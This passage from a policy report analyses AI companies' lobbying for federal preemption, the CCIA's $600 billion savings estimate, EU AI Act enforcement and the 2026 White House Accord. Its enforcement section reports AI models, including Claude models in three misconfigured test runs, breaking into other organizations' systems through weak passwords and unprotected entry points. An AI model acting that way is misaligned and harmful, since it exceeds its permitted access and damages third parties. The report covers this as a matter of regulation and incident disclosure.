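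Microsoft's case is more suspicious. The company had not asked for preemption in its submission either, but the Financial Times reported that a lobbyist was pushing for the ten-year freeze on behalf of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. An anonymous industry lobbyist told Obsolete that the big companies all wanted the freeze but feared looking greedy if they asked for it directly. This is a single source, but the account is consistent with the Financial Times report. American Edge, a group that has received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, also bought advertisements supporting the freeze.

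Companies kept lobbying after the defeat in the Senate. According to Investor.bg's *OpenAI, Meta и Google се съпротивляват на идеята за щатска регулация*, a Bulgarian version of a Bloomberg report, they persuaded the White House to include a milder measure in its AI plan of July 2025. The plan directed agencies to keep AI funding away from states with overly restrictive rules. Lobbyists said anonymously that they were still seeking a ten-year ban.

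Anthropic says that since 2024 its condition for preemption has been a very strong federal standard. The gap between that position and its leaked draft bill is the best documented among these companies. This does not show that Anthropic is the least candid of them, since whatever bill text its competitors have shown to Congress mostly has not leaked.

### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA, which lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, supplied the economic argument for preemption. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) adds two kinds of savings for the federal government. The smaller one comes from cheaper contractors. The government will spend about $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years. CCIA supposes that preemption would raise contractors' use of AI by 20 percent, and that AI makes workers 15 percent more productive, so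 the saving is

0.20 × 0.15 × $1,300 billion = $39 billion.

CCIA offers no evidence for the 20 percent. The larger saving is extra tax revenue. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that AI would raise US output by 1.5 percent by 2035. CCIA phases this gain in over ten years, which adds up to about $3.24 trillion of extra output. The federal government collects about 17.3 percent of output in taxes, so it would receive

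0.173 × $3,240 billion ≈ $561 billion.

CCIA mistakenly attributes the whole 1.5 percent gain to preemption. Penn Wharton was estimating the effect of AI itself, so CCIA would be right only if state laws were going to eliminate every economic benefit of AI.

CCIA's own assumption about contractors gives a more reasonable figure. If preemption raises AI use by 20 percent and the economic gain rises in proportion, preemption accounts for 20 of every 120 dollars of gain, or a sixth. A sixth of $561 billion is about $94 billion, which brings the total to $133 billion instead of $600 billion. This estimate still relies on the unverified 20 percent increase and leaves out any harm that the state laws would have prevented.

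CCIA did use the lowest of four forecasts of AI's effect on the economy, but its results depend heavily on its inputs. Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), by the same economist, had put the savings at up to $269 billion. In the later estimate, the tax part nearly tripled, while the contractor part fell from $65 billion to $39 billion.

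Broadband Breakfast notes that no independent estimate supports the figure. CCIA also assumes that state laws will often conflict, forcing companies to choose which state's law to follow. A reporter for Obsolete asked supporters of the freeze to name two state laws that a company could not obey at the same time. One supporter answered that state bills used 57 different definitions of AI. Differing definitions are a nuisance for companies, but they do not make it impossible to obey both laws.

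### Whether the money changed any law

The industry's spending has won it little legislation. The ten-year freeze failed. In May 2026 CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Meta's California committee spent about $1.2 million on Xavier Becerra, who now promises to write a shutdown power into law.

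New York's RAISE Act is the most likely exception. Hochul insisted on weakening it about a month after Leading the Future began its campaign against Bores. But companies were also lobbying her directly, and she may have had her own reasons for wanting to match California. The money seems to have had more effect on the White House, where companies got part of what they wanted without a vote in Congress.

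The November elections made broad preemption much less likely. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In an NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Representative Trahan may now advance her rewritten FRONTIER Act without her Republican co-author. However, preemption had already failed in a Republican-controlled Congress, so the elections cannot be the only reason for its failure.

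A strict federal law will be hard to pass too. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans, and they are far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a Trump veto. Well-funded opponents can usually stop a bill under these conditions, but that leaves existing state laws in place. US banks needed only to block a new rule in 2023, whereas AI companies that want preemption need Congress to pass a law that overrides state laws. Until it does, states can keep adding laws, and Democrats have just taken full control of six more state governments.

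Leading the Future says it will keep spending in the 2028 campaign. After the midterms its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, reminded supporters of regulation that it "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate," a requirement that also applies to preemption.

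## Compliance by AI developers: the European code and the White House Accord

The European Union's AI Act has applied to frontier developers since August 2025, longer than any American law on frontier models. Europe is therefore the best place to see how these companies respond to a rule once it applies to them. One of them had suggested that it might leave Europe rather than comply.

### Altman's remark of May 2023

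On May 24, 2023, while the EU was negotiating the Act, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman complained at an event in London that the draft would over-regulate AI. Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Altman backtracks after threatening to exit Europe over overregulation concerns* quotes him as saying, "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating." European lawmakers were annoyed, and Kim van Sparrentak, who had worked on the Act, said they would not be "blackmailed." By that Friday Altman had written that OpenAI "of course" had no plans to leave.

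Taken literally, the remark meant almost nothing, since any company that cannot comply with a law has to leave. But Altman also said he had heard that the draft was "going to get pulled back," according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*, so he knew the text could still change. The threat was also hard to believe because, as The Decoder (2023) pointed out, leaving would have given Google a market of more than 500 million people.

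OpenAI stayed in the EU and signed its code of practice in 2025. That August, it asked California to accept the code in place of the state's own requirements. This doesn't prove that Altman was bluffing about leaving, because the rule changed in the meantime. He had worried mainly that the Act would classify OpenAI's general models as "high-risk," which would have brought much heavier duties. Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied against this the year before, and the final Act did not automatically put such models in that category. It would therefore take stricter rules than the Act as passed to make OpenAI leave, but nobody knows whether the draft of May 2023 was strict enough.

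### What the Act requires

The Act's model rules cover "general-purpose" models, which can do many kinds of task. Every developer of such a model must document it for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. These risks include biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). These developers must have outside experts test the models, monitor them after release, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the model rules.

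These duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for neglecting them until a year later. Models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025).

Europe's maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal for a company with €500 million in revenue, and €15 million is roughly 15 times California's maximum per violation. A company with €20 billion in revenue could be fined up to €600 million.

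Besides imposing fines, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. In California, OpenAI has not accepted a stop order from anyone outside the company, but it already does business in Europe, where a regulator can take its models off the market. The European power is narrower than the Californian proposal because it covers only sales in Europe, so a developer could keep training the model and using it internally at home. Still, OpenAI's conduct in Europe suggests that it can tolerate some kinds of stop order.

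### What a company gains by signing the code

The Act's duties are so broad that a company could easily be unsure whether it had met them. In July 2025 a group of independent experts published a Code of Practice that turns these duties into specific steps. The Transparency chapter contains a standard form for documenting a model. The Copyright chapter sets out what a copyright policy should include. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and developers that sign it must write a safety framework, apply it to each model and report the results to the AI Office.

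Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that they compare their own measures with the code's, item by item, and warns that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models. For companies that sign, the Commission mostly checks whether they follow the code, and it promised to be patient with those that needed time to carry out every commitment. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that signatories could expect smaller fines. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

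A company that intends to comply with the Act therefore has little to lose by signing the code. The US government exaggerated when it complained that the Commission was forcing American companies to sign, but the Commission did make refusing more troublesome than signing.

### Who signed and why

The table compares the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which lists the signatories, with the voluntary accord that several of the same companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

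| Company | European code | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | All three chapters | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | All three chapters | Did not sign |
| xAI | Safety and Security only | Signed |
| Meta, Nvidia | Did not sign | Signed |

Anthropic said in July 2025 that the code matched principles of transparency and safety the company had long supported. OpenAI announced that it intended to sign and planned to expand in Europe. Google signed reluctantly. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe, especially if they departed from existing copyright law or exposed trade secrets. xAI said it supported AI safety but called the copyright provisions overreach and other parts harmful to innovation. Meta's Joel Kaplan said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

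Google and xAI objected to the copyright rules much more than to the safety rules. This makes sense because the leading developers already had safety frameworks, while a strict copyright policy could affect the data that every model learns from. It does not explain why Meta did not follow xAI in signing only the safety chapter. Meta was publishing its models' weights at the time, so it had little control over how people used them, which may have made the safety chapter harder for it to follow than for its competitors. Kaplan's objection also had some merit, because a company that signs a code stricter than the law takes on duties it could have avoided.

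Meta did not leave Europe over the Act, but it had already withheld a product. In July 2024 it said it would not release its next Llama models, which could process images, in the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable. Its main concern seems to have been data protection law. Withholding one product costs a company much less than leaving a market, and the decision can be reversed quickly. A firm may therefore withhold a product over a much lighter regulatory burden than would make it leave the market.

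### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. It asked some of the leading developers about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks about compliance. Some of them may not have broken the rules, since older models have until 2027 to comply. But publishing a summary is one of the Act's easier duties, and dozens of companies had apparently not done so a year after the duty began. Mätzler, who represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been "very cooperative" until then.

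The summer's break-ins were harder cases. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched more than 140,000 of its own test runs. It found three in which Claude models had used weak passwords and unprotected entry points to gain access to other organizations' systems. Someone had set up the tests wrongly and left them connected to the internet. Both companies published what they had found. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports, citing Euronews, that the Commission considered these accounts insufficient and demanded more.

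On November 6 the AI Office sent the two companies another set of questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters in Lisbon that developers had been reporting incidents, as the Act requires, but her staff did not know how many there had been or which had happened in Europe. They had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). So the companies seem to have met the wording of the reporting duty, at least in part, without giving the regulator the overall view that the reports are supposed to provide. Virkkunen partly excused them by saying that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

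It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and legal experts consulted by Euronews doubted that it applied. A Commission official said it can apply when a model escapes from a test and affects the European market. If the experts are right, the Act has the same gap that OpenAI has asked California to close in SB 53, and it would be odd for the company to rely on that gap in the EU.

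The Commission was planning formal investigations of both companies and might open them in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The Commission might allege that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. By early December the Commission said it had only asked questions, and it had not found that either company broke the Act.

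The Commission has reasons to move slowly. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). President Trump also accused the EU of "robbing" American companies when it announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and in some cases to August 2028, but it kept the duties for model developers on schedule.

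### Safety frameworks

Europe's code and California's SB 53 both require a large developer to write a safety framework and follow it. Writing one was the easier requirement to meet, because most of the leading developers already had a framework before they could be penalized under either law for lacking one. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, had promised to publish such frameworks.

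In California, a developer publishes its framework but may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. In Europe, a developer that follows the code gives the AI Office its framework and a report on each model, but has to publish only summaries, and only where these help to reduce the risks. California relies on journalists and watchdog groups to notice what is missing, while Europe relies on a small office to read everything. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a full description of a safeguard against hacking would help hackers. But it also means that nobody outside the company and the regulator can tell whether a redaction was necessary or just suited the company.

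OpenAI treated its GPT-5.3-Codex model as having high cyberattack capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to stop such a model from acting against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work by itself for long periods, and that it had no evidence this one could. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

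OpenAI may well be right about what it meant. But someone who read the framework literally could not have known that the promise was so narrow, and the purpose of publishing a framework is to let outsiders hold the company to it. Because of SB 53, the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, whereas under the promises of 2024 it could only have accused the company of hypocrisy.

The safeguards themselves are the expensive part of compliance. OpenAI did not say how much the safeguards it introduced after the Hugging Face break-in cost, but it said they had delayed its research. On September 28, 2026, it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Altman told CNBC the next day that the company was "pacing" its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model," according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.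 No law had ordered OpenAI to do this, so the delay is weak evidence of what SB 53 or the AI Act costs. It is better evidence that OpenAI can bear much larger costs than those of the laws it opposed in 2024 and 2025, at least for a while and soon after an embarrassing incident involving its own models.

### The White House Accord

On the day of that interview, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for AI. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon came to the lunch but did not sign.

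The Accord is a one-page voluntary agreement that sets no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding." Each company promised to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to ensure that they do not hack into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator would each check that this monitoring works. An independent committee of the board would receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

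It also had no dates until December 3, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical controls |
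| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

A company could meet the December deadline for auditors by signing a contract on December 31, because the Accord sets no date for the auditor to finish any work. The companies choose their own auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text sets no common method of testing. The auditor judges whether the company's controls are "operating as intended," so, as with the Illinois audits, a company could pass with weak controls that work as designed. Unlike the nuclear industry's own inspectors, an auditor under the Accord has no regulator to back its findings, only the client's board.

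The Accord still has some value. The auditors should be in place a year before the audits that Illinois requires, and they will cover Meta, which avoided the European code. AP points out that the companies were already doing, or had already promised, some of what they agreed to, but this was probably less true of some signers than others.

### Why promise before the law requires it

A voluntary promise can save a firm money by making a law less likely. The invented firm from the first section would lose $200 million a year under a rule of strictness 50. If a voluntary program costs the firm $10 million a year, the program pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that rule by more than 5 percentage points.

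Meta's part in the Accord fits this calculation. Zuckerberg had the idea while talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner and then circulated the draft (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). His company had refused a detailed code backed by a regulator and had funded committees that wanted fewer state rules. It then wrote a one-page text with no regulator, five weeks before an election in which AI was unpopular. Zuckerberg may have meant it when he called the Accord "a start," but a firm that was only hedging would have done much the same.

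The motive is less clear for the others. Altman, Amodei and Musk had called for more government oversight earlier in September, and Trump had dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy," according to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026). A company that wanted binding rules could not get them from this White House, and might reasonably have signed the Accord instead. Amodei sounded unenthusiastic at the event, saying that how to address the risks was "still under discussion." Refusing to sign would also have been awkward for Anthropic, which was already in a legal fight with the administration.

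### Delaying law or preparing it

On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill. Outside the White House, Johnson praised the industry's "statement of principles" but did not commit to any legislation. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) also quotes Warner's co-sponsor, Brian Schatz, who asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would really regulate themselves.

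The Accord clearly gave Johnson something to cite, but it probably did not kill Warner's bill. The bill needed the consent of every senator, and Cruz opposed it for other reasons. He thought it gave the Commerce Department too much power, and he wanted a role for independent judges and limits on state laws. He was also working on his own bill.

The record of earlier promises is mixed. In July 2023 the Biden White House announced *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* on safety and security, and said it would follow them with an executive order and seek bipartisan legislation. The order, issued that October, required developers to report safety tests for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but Trump rescinded it soon after returning to office. Congress never passed the legislation, so the commitments failed as preparation for a federal law.

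They had more influence elsewhere. California, New York and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act all adopted the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California made the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul compulsory within two years, and Anthropic found SB 53 easier to support because it already had one. Voluntary promises can therefore make a law more likely, because the firms that kept them find the law easier to comply with, even if they made the promises hoping to avoid one.

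AI companies sometimes want regulation, if the terms suit them. In June 2026 Trump signed an order suggesting that developers let the government review new models for 30 days before release. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reports that the developers hoped the order would strengthen their case for a federal law to deal with the patchwork of state rules, and that Altman was on Capitol Hill the day after the signing.

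The Accord's signers agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Their minimum standards are due four weeks after the new Congress takes office, and Democrats will then be able to ask each signer whether it is time to codify the steps.
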